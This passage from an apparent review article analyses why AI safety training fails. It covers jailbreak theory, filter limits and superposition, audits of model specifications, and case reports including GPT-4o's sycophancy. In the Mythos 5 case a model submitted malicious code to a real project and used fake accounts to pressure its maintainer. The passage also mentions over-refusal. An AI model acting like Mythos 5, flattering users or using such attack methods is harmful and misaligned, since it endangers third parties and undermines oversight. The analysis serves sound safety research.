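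The total evidence also has to grow large enough to overcome the low starting weight. If the first sentence provided 0.5 nats and each later one provided half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 1 nat. The odds would less than triple, so no prompt of this kind could overcome a starting weight of one in a million. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly enough. In their main measurement on Llama 2, the evidence stayed at roughly 20 nats per sentence or more, but the prompts were short.

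The score covers only the next sentence. A single insult makes a reply impolite, but someone planning an attack needs a long answer that is mostly correct. Wolf and colleagues say they could apply the theory to paragraphs instead of sentences, but the values of α and d would change, and they haven't measured either value for long technical answers.

The theorem's main limitation is that it doesn't establish how hard it is to find a prompt that works. The proof builds one by sampling text from the ill-behaved component, which an attacker can't access. Wolf and colleagues instead trained a badly behaved copy to sample from, but that requires a model they could download and examples of the behavior. An attacker who already has a model that writes weapon instructions has little need to get them from another. Other prompts would also work if they were much more likely under P₋ than under P₊, but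 the theorem doesn't establish how long it would take to find one, so it is compatible with attackers having to work harder against some newer models.

The theorem also covers only the model, not any filter around it. A filter could block the prompts that the proof constructs, since they consist of text typical of the ill-behaved component and should be fairly easy to spot. Disguised prompts would be harder to catch, but the proof doesn't show that one always exists.

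Attackers who adapt to a published defense have defeated most of the defenses they tried to break, which supports the pessimists. We would expect this if models are inherently vulnerable, but also if most of these defenses had faults their designers could have fixed.

### Training that never reaches zero

Wolf and colleagues' theorem no longer applies if training reduces α to zero, so it matters whether training can remove a behavior completely. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, study training that preserves support, meaning that every answer with a nonzero probability before training keeps a nonzero probability afterwards. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has this property at its exact optimum.

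Their first theorem is that harmful answers remain possible after such training. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't establish how likely those answers are. Probabilities of one in ten and one in a trillion trillion both satisfy the theorem, but only the first would matter to users.

Dutt and colleagues then argue that a filter with limited computation can't remove the remaining harm either. Their argument applies only to filters that must pass on one of the model's own answers, since a filter that replaced every answer with a stock refusal would let nothing harmful through. Part of the argument also relies on cryptography. If some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, someone could construct a model whose harmful answers look harmless to any fast filter. The paper only sketches the proofs, and a model constructed to hide harm may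 have little in common with one that a company trains to avoid it.

They tested several filters around open models and gave each filter up to 64 answers per prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs for the filter that chose the answer with the fewest signs of risk.

| Answers the filter could examine | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Nemotron-3-Super (120B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 24 |
| 16 | 28 | 12 |
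| 64 | 26 | 9 |

Dutt and colleagues describe the rates as reaching a plateau above zero, but in their published results the rates were still falling at the largest budget for every model and filter. Nemotron's fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 answers. They measured harm with a list of keywords and phrases, without human grading.

The remaining failures also look too frequent to be the leftover probability that the theorem describes. If each answer from the Llama model had an independent 42 percent chance of being harmful, all 16 answers would be harmful for only about one prompt in a million, so a perfect judge choosing among them would almost never fail. The measured failure rate was 28 percent. Either the filter often failed to recognize a safe answer, or some prompts nearly always produced harmful ones. Better filters or better training could address both problems without reducing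 the probability of a harmful answer to exactly zero.

### The best trade between reward and KL divergence

Another 2026 result gives the most that training can gain for a given amount of change to the model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work with the usual reinforcement learning objective, in which β is the weight on the KL penalty, π₀ the starting model and π the trained one. The researchers, who are at Apple, prove that at the exact optimum

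gain in average reward = β × [ KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + KL( π₀ ‖ π ) ]

The two divergences measure the same change from opposite directions, and they usually differ. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 10 percent of the time and a safe one otherwise. The reward is 1 for the safe answer and 0 for the harmful one, and β is 0.5. At the optimum, the probability of the harmful answer falls to about 1.5 percent, so the average reward rises by 0.085. The divergences are 0.061 and 0.110 nats, and β times their sum is also 0.085.

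In this example, removing the harmful answer entirely would mean a KL( π ‖ π₀ ) of only 0.105 nats, so a limit on how far training may move the model doesn't by itself make removal impossible. The optimum leaves some harm because removing the rest would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward, and a smaller β would leave less. The formula also concerns the average reward on a given request, so it doesn't show that an attacker can find a different request on which the model fails.

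Actual training falls well short of this limit. The researchers compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with best-of-N sampling on a safety task and a summarization task, using small open models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Best-of-N came close to the greatest possible reward at every level of divergence, while the two algorithms stayed far below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. Some of what looks like an inherent limit may therefore be the result of inefficient training. However, best-of-N takes a lot of computation to run because it generates many answers for each request.

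Reducing β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If a reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, that answer's relative probability under the optimal policy rises by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models reduces the problem if their errors cancel out. Averaging doesn't help with a mistake that all the models share.

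### Superposition as a physical cause

None of these proofs deals with what happens inside a network. One proposed internal cause of the weakness is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the network represents it as a direction in its activations. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) that Llama 3 8B has activations of that size and has to choose among more than 128,000 tokens. At least some of the directions it uses must therefore overlap.

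When directions overlap, activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once. Suppose 20 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, and the network ignores any reading below 0.5. One of them at full strength adds only 0.05. An attacker who finds an input that activates all 20 adds 1.0, and the network responds as if feature j were present.

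Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial weakness in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then restore them. They changed the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature appeared in the training data. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks harder to attack and reduced their superposition. In these networks, changing either property changed the other, which is better evidence of causation than a correlation alone.

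Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. They used the overlaps between the directions a network learned for different classes to calculate which change to an input should best fool it. An automated search for attacks found changes that matched the calculated ones with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions that didn't overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

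They also tested classifiers that sort small photographs into 10 classes. In classifiers whose final representation had only 2 dimensions, the overlaps between classes correlated at 0.89 with an attack's side effects on unrelated classes. With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Yet the classifiers with more dimensions remained easy to attack, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), so reducing the overlap between classes in the last layer evidently didn't make them robust. The weakness might come from overlaps in earlier layers or have another cause.

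The evidence from larger image networks is indirect because nobody can yet count their features. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild activations from a small number of features. It rebuilt them more accurately for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, which suggests that these versions had less superposition. But Shi and colleagues cite another study that used a different counting method and found that the number of features sometimes rose as a network became more robust. They conclude that superposition can cause adversarial weakness in controlled examples, but researchers don't know how often it does in ordinary networks. Stevinson and colleagues likewise claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause the weakness, not that it is necessary.

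This result is even harder to apply to chatbots. Superposition might explain why strange strings of tokens, found by automated search, can defeat a refusal. In the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, such strings nearly always left the internal signal of harm in place, so the interference would have to act on the refusal instead. Interference between unrelated features seems a poor explanation for persuasion and false pretexts, which work through the meaning of ordinary sentences.

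### Failures without an adversary

Wolf and colleagues' formula does not depend on what the user intends. Someone in despair might accidentally make a model more likely to encourage that despair by writing pages that resemble conversations in which people encourage one another's despair. To show that this happens, researchers would have to measure how much evidence such messages provide for the badly behaved component, and Wolf and colleagues measured only text from models they had trained to behave badly. Most ordinary messages should make such replies less likely, because they are more typical of the well-behaved component.

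Chance alone would also produce a few failures. If one conversation in a million went wrong from the start, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 failures a day. But the failures in the CCDH and ChatGPT for Teens tests were far too common to be chance events or rare behaviors brought out by unusual text. Wolf and colleagues only briefly mention failures that occur without an attack, citing earlier work in which some unwanted behaviors became more common with more reinforcement learning. That finding suggests a problem with what the training rewarded.

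Superposition could also cause accidental errors if a benign but unusual input happened to activate many overlapping features. Stevinson and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, since natural inputs activate few features at once. Their experiments measured only deliberate attacks.

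## Audits of the written rules that models are trained to follow

The failures in the CCDH and ChatGPT for Teens tests were common enough to suggest that the models may have been trained to follow the wrong rules. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have checked developers' specifications for faults.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two rules in OpenAI's Model Spec that can contradict each other. The first is that a model transforming a user's text should change only what the user asked it to change, and the second is that code someone will use should run without syntax errors. If a user pastes in code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and reply with only code, the model has to break one of the two rules.

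Rules can also fail to cover a situation, or be too general to distinguish a good answer from a poor one. In the stress test that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense. OpenAI's models all declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Every answer complied with the Model Spec, although only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

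Competent readers can also interpret the same wording differently. When a parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, one of OpenAI's models wrote it. Two AI judges checked the course against the Spec's rules on accuracy. OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it left out well-established theories.

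Coarse rules underspecify a model's behavior, as D'Amour and colleagues found that training and testing do. Two models can both pass a compliance check against such rules even if one is much less useful to someone in danger.

### Scenarios that force a choice between values

Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had found in real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and, for each pair, had AI models write a request that no answer could fully satisfy. The models also wrote versions in which the user already favored one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, including over 300,000 that differed enough to be worth analyzing separately.

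Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus rated every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations:

D = max( SD of the ratings for value 1, SD of the ratings for value 2 )

Suppose five models respond to the request for a paragraph promising the board huge savings from a move to the cloud, and get ratings of 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1 for following the user's instructions. The mean is 4, the squared distances from it add up to 22, and the standard deviation is √(22/5), or about 2.1. If their ratings for serving the company's interests are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the standard deviation is about 0.6. The disagreement score is the larger of the two, 2.1. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high,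 which is possible only if at least two models' ratings are 3 or more points apart.

In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged widely.

To test whether disagreement pointed to faulty rules, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole Model Spec and judge the five OpenAI models' answers. Each judge could call an answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers flagged the answer if the majority verdict was anything other than compliant. They flagged all five answers in 9.7 percent of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7 percent of those with the least. Because a flag can mean "ambiguous", not every model clearly broke the rules in all of these scenarios.

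The table covers three random samples of 1,000 scenarios each. The first three rows are percentages of scenarios, and the last row is calculated from the two above it.

| Result for OpenAI's five models | All scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer flagged | 76.1 | 39.3 | 17.9 |
| At least one answer flagged | 23.9 | 60.7 | 82.1 |
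| All five answers flagged | 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Of the scenarios with a flag, share with all five flagged | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

### Whether disagreement means the rules are faulty

Zhang and colleagues reason that if the rules are clear and the models give very different answers, at least one answer should comply. If none does, complying may be impossible. They read examples of scenarios where no answer complied and found conflicts between rules, such as one between assuming that users mean well and withholding information that might be risky.

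But the scenarios were built to be hard, and hard requests cause failures of every kind. The last row of the table shows that when at least one answer was flagged, the chance that all five were flagged was only slightly higher in the high-disagreement samples. Most of the rise in unanimous failure therefore accompanies a general rise in failure. Even where the models disagreed most, at least one answer passed in about 90 percent of scenarios, so in the judges' view the rules usually left an acceptable option.

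Another weakness is that the judges often disagreed. On average, two judges agreed on 72 percent of the answers. They flagged about 40 percent of answers, and two judges who did that at random would agree 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the greatest possible improvement. Here it is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which is only moderate agreement. If one judge's flag had been enough to flag an answer, the share of high-disagreement scenarios with five flagged answers would have been 49.4 percent instead of 9.7 percent.

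Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the judges' disagreements to different readings of the rules, which would be evidence that the wording is unclear. The examples they publish, such as the homeschool course, fit this explanation. However, AI judges can also misread a clear rule, so a panel of human readers would be a better test of whether the wording is unclear.

Differences in training can also cause models to disagree. The twelve models came from four companies, so a disagreement between Claude and GPT-4.1 is weak evidence about OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's own five models differed in size and training, and Xie and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know which version of the Spec OpenAI used for each. Sometimes a model breaks a clear rule. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden, although OpenAI's models are supposed to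 take an objective point of view.

A search for disagreement between models would miss cases where they all get a rule wrong in the same way. For example, all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, even though the Spec allowed them to present any side of a debate.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern, that tests forcing a model to choose between values can make a weak preference look firm. When they let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to abstract questions about which value mattered more, the models did so at least 48 percent of the time. This concern matters less for Zhang and colleagues' results, because their models wrote free answers and could hedge, although many users in the scenarios demanded that they not do so.

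### Reading the text for contradictions

Xie and colleagues avoided these problems by auditing the text of the Model Spec instead of the models' behavior. They divided the version of 18 August 2026 into 405 rules and sorted them by topic into 32 groups. They compared only rules with the same level of authority, because a higher-level rule overrides a lower-level one. Claude Opus 5 searched each group for contradictions five times. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the Spec resolved the conflict.

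The search produced 13 possible contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers dropped the requirement to justify each report, the same model produced 221, of which three were real. In most of the others, an exception, an example or the order of authority already resolved the apparent conflict.

Besides the case of the broken code, the confirmed contradictions concern:

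- local laws that require a model to leave something out and also forbid it to mention the omission
- a fictional speech in favor of slavery, where one rule calls for a condemnation and another for none
- a false sentence that a developer wants translated without comment
- a parent who has put a child at risk and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom."

The last case is doubtful because one of the two rules permits polite reassurance but doesn't require it, so a model that withholds it breaks neither rule. In its own account of the Spec, OpenAI also says it addresses this conflict by allowing politeness but not white lies that amount to flattery.

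None of the five contradictions would explain why a chatbot helps someone plan a bombing. The Spec has 190 rules at its highest level of authority, which neither users nor developers can override, and the reviewers confirmed no contradictions among them. This is fairly good evidence that contradictions don't cause the most dangerous failures. The Spec may still have other faults, because the search covered only conflicts between pairs of rules and could not detect vague wording or situations the rules don't address.

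### How annotators depart from principles

Written rules affect a model only through training data, which people or other models have to judge. Reward models learn from these judgments how to balance helpfulness with harmlessness, which is already difficult for them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines how much freedom people and models have in making these judgments. It calls this freedom discretion, the legal term for the freedom a judge has when weighing principles that don't settle a case.

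One audit used GPT-4o to judge which answer each of 21 principles favored in every pair from two public sets of human preferences, Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles included rejecting cruelty, protecting free speech and being helpful. They conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and in the rest they agreed or favored neither answer.

When the principles agreed on which answer was better, the human annotators still chose the other one in 28.9 percent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in the PKU data. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the principles. That is unfair to the annotators, who weren't working from these 21 principles. Anthropic largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was harmful. The percentages also rely on GPT-4o's judgments of which answer the principles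 favored, which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation.

The finding still matters for the specification explanation because preference data contains its own standard. If a developer publishes new principles but keeps the old data, the model learns from both.

Some of the annotators' priorities are also lost in later training. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each won when it conflicted with another. On Anthropic's data, two reward models trained on the human choices reversed the annotators' order for 14 and 21 percent of the pairs of principles. A Llama-3 8B chat model reversed 69 percent before reinforcement learning with such a reward model and 71 percent afterwards. The training barely changed that model's priorities, so clearer principles would not have helped it. However, the researchers measured its priorities by asking which of two answers it preferred,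 and the answers it writes itself might have changed more.

### Whether models follow the rules they have

A compliance audit takes the rules as given and measures how often models follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies, with 20 prompts for each of 118 published rules. With each company's own model as the judge, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules 81.6 percent of the time, OpenAI's followed OpenAI's 75.9 percent, and Google's followed Google's 64 percent. Google's rules came from an older project called Sparrow, and Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that it's unclear whether they still apply to the company's models. *SpecEval* selected prompts likely to produce both good and bad answers, so its rates don't show how often models follow the rules in ordinary use.

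A flawed rule can cause a low score. Under one OpenAI rule, a model should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice and a disclaimer about its lack of training. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which the person in danger needed. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the rule was badly worded. A model trained strictly on it would follow the rule more closely but be less safe.

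OpenAI's own audit is more informative about how well models follow rules that people understand. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts, most of them simple everyday requests. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt and a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. The older models are at some disadvantage because the audit used rules written after their training.

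GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87 percent of the prompts and failed about 77. A person had been able to determine what the rules required, so most of those failures are hard to blame on the wording. Some may be minor, since an answer had to score at least 6 out of 7 to pass. The notes also made the automated grader more accurate, which suggests that the text of the Spec alone was sometimes unclear.

### What the latest revisions changed

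In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind revisions, it can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, it can't cover every situation, and models can generalize from it in unintended ways. None of these is a fault in the rules, and the last two are forms of poor transfer. But OpenAI also says it regularly revises the text to resolve ambiguities. It expects some non-compliance because it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior.

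OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes the company made to its written rules on 18 August. It clarified how models should handle false premises and relate to teenagers, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering. Xie and colleagues audited this version, and one of the contradictions they confirmed involves a false premise. If a developer's software needs only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", the model can't both point out the error and leave out all comment. The clarification evidently didn't settle how the rule on false premises interacts with another part of the document. OpenAI could look for such conflicts before each release, since Xie and colleagues' search cost only $55.62.

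Ahmed and colleagues were able to divide Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 49 separate statements, which would be much harder with the long version of January 2026. In the new version, Askell and colleagues distinguish between giving Claude clear rules and cultivating good judgment. Relying more on judgment should produce fewer outright contradictions, but it gives auditors less to check and leaves more open to interpretation.

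How a company teaches its rules can matter as much as what they are. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to a test greatly reduced blackmail in that test but didn't improve Claude's results on a separate assessment of its behavior. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, improved its behavior in new situations.

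Publishing compliance rates could make the rules worse. Chan warns that developers under pressure to show good results might write vaguer rules or leave out hard-to-follow ones. Compliance would then rise without any change in the models.

### Failures that broke a clear rule

The specification explanation can't account for failures where the rules made the right answer clear, which include most successful jailbreaks. OpenAI uses a request for help making a bomb as its example of when the hard safety limits come first, so the rule for that request was clear. Unclear rules also wouldn't explain why the jailbreak NBC News tried worked much better on GPT-5-mini than on GPT-5.

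Some failures also broke clear rules when no one was attacking the model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model flattered users more. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this violated OpenAI's specification, and that the company blamed how it had weighted different kinds of feedback. According to Chan, Grok made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorized change to its system prompt. xAI had not published a specification, but the cause was outside the training anyway.

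The evidence from ChatGPT for Teens is less clear. The model sometimes followed OpenAI's rules for users under 18 closely, so its failures to refer teenagers to help look more like the result of unreliable training than of bad rules. But the testers set their own standard for a good reply, and a reply without a hotline number doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's rules.

The GAO study better supports the specification explanation. OpenAI judged that only three of ChatGPT's original responses fell short of its policies. If that is right, the policies permitted everything else that ChatGPT contributed to the investigators' attack plan, and a model that followed them perfectly would have given the same help. OpenAI could tighten the policies, but stricter rules would also block engineers and students with an innocent reason to ask.

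## Case reports of failures traced to training

When a model misbehaves badly enough to attract attention, its developer sometimes publishes an explanation. The developer can inspect the training data, rewards and internal tests, which outsiders can't, but it also decides what to disclose. It therefore helps to separate what happened from the cause the developer named and the evidence it gave.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

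In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and began to withdraw the update the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to a combination of training changes in this update. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them into a single model, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. They aimed to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

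A modest change in reward weights can have this effect. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a quarter of the reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.65 to 0.60. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and reinforcement learning will make flattery more likely.

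OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment to support it. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had given a vaguer reason, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because it could go wrong in unknown ways.

OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the general tests of behavior looked good. A trial with a small number of users also looked good, but OpenAI judged it by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. The new reward had trained the model to earn that kind of approval, so the trial was a poor check on the model's behavior. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released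 it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the negative impact, and the next day it started rolling back to the previous model. The restored model gave more balanced answers, so something in the update had probably caused the extra flattery. But the rollback removed all the changes at once. To show that the thumbs-up signal was responsible, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without that signal and compare the results. A successful repair doesn't identify the cause either, since the new system prompt reduced a problem that apparently came from training.

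The case supports the broader form of the conflict explanation, in which any two training goals can push a model toward different behavior. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, so the written rules didn't cause the failure. However, the case also fits what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, because two versions of GPT-4o had looked good in OpenAI's tests but behaved differently in use.

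### Safeguards in long conversations

In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones (*OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, THE Journal, 2025). The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT first refers someone to a suicide hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

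"Degrade" is misleading if taken literally, because the network stays the same throughout a conversation and its training doesn't wear off. The text that the model responds to does change, but OpenAI's example doesn't show whether the length of that text or its content matters more. Poor transfer, conflict or lost context could be responsible, as in the earlier example of a long chat about dieting.

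A lawsuit over the teenager's death alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did. By October 2026 OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, according to a Digital Trends summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, and noted that some cases also involved other AI models. These allegations and reported links don't establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, and they are even weaker evidence of which part of its training failed.

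OpenAI has published more evidence about its repairs than about the cause. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 after working with mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the August and October versions on prompts that do not represent ordinary traffic. The mental health score rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent, and the score for emotional reliance on the chatbot from 50.7 to 97.6 percent. The score for prompts about an intention to self-harm was already 87.4 percent and rose to 93.3 percent.

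Scores rose most on the subjects where the older version had done worst, as we would expect if its training had neglected those subjects. But the experts may also have clarified what a good answer was, which would fit the specification explanation. The scores don't separate short conversations from long ones, so they can't show why safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer.

Digital Trends reports that, in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99 percent of responses, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. If failures were independent, someone who received 40 replies would have a 33 percent chance of at least one failure with the newer models and an almost 100 percent chance with the earlier one. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, in which case fewer people would encounter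 one.

Neither average shows whether compliance falls as a conversation continues. OpenAI could show this by publishing separate rates for, say, the fifth, twentieth and hundredth replies.

Outside tests also showed improvement. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These models differ from GPT-4o in so many ways that we can't tell from these comparisons which repair worked. OpenAI also changed the product by moving sensitive conversations to safer models and later adding safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time.

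### Mythos 5 after an attack had begun

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organizations can use, in a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and ran the model without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations.

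In the run Anthropic examined most closely, the intended methods failed. Mythos 5 mistakenly treated a public software project as part of the simulated network and submitted malicious code to it. When the project's maintainer rejected the code, the model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused again. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic replayed this run from chosen points and edited what the model read. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports the results. Before the attack, a warning in the model's notes that real people could get hurt reduced the share of replays in which it attacked from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers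 raised this to 5 percent. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic also told the model that it was on an "incorrect path" to its goal, but the model remained very hard to redirect.

Anthropic calls this effect momentum. After several steps, the model's own progress notes led it to treat its approach as sound. The replays are better evidence than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o, because the researchers changed the model's input and measured the effect. A warning given before the attack worked much better than one given during it, but the replays don't show how training produced this behavior.

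Momentum resembles the tendency of chat models to continue a harmful answer once someone has written its opening. But safety training that affects only the first few tokens can't fully explain the attack, because the attack continued through many separate steps and the model began each one with new text.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It often justified this with invalid arguments that the people were part of the simulation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model never made the opposite mistake of wrongly arguing that its targets were real. This fits the conflict explanation,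 because the model could recognize the harm but gave priority to its task.

The two investigations differ on whether warnings help. AISI edited a summary of the model's progress to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. In Anthropic's investigation, an early warning sharply reduced the attack rate. The warnings may have differed in wording or timing, and the model may have noticed that AISI's targets were simulated.

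In Anthropic's replays, three other models attacked in 0 to 13 percent of runs from the point at which Mythos 5 attacked 83 percent of the time, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested.

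Anthropic had already searched its training for a cause after earlier incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In September 2026 it identified two tendencies, recklessness and biased reasoning, but no single root cause. Biased reasoning meant that a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic found it in records of reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training progressed, which suggests that the training tasks didn't directly reward it. Adding more tasks that teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

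The success of the extra tasks fits the transfer explanation, but it also fits the conflict explanation, because such tasks give good conduct more influence on the total reward. Anthropic also admitted that it had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, which fits the transfer explanation. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published before the AISI test, favors the conflict explanation. It reported that the model sometimes acted recklessly for a user's goals and that its internal activity indicated awareness that such actions were wrong.

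### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra for the time being. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. The model was much better at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

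The AP account gives no failure rate and identifies no cause in training, so it isn't evidence for any particular explanation of why the model exceeded its authority. The case is better evidence of how OpenAI decides what to release. In 2025 the company overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o because the measurements looked good. It later promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when other results were favorable, and the Astra decision is consistent with that promise.

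### Coding the four cases

In the table, "supported" means published evidence favors an explanation as a cause or contributing factor. "Possible" means the explanation fits the facts but nobody has tested it well. "Unlikely" means a known fact about the case counts against it as a main cause. "Unclear" means there is too little information to judge.

| Explanation | GPT-4o flattery | Long conversations | Mythos 5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
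|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Supported | Possible | Supported | Unclear |
| Transfer | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unclear |
| Shallow training | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unclear |
| Specification | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unclear |
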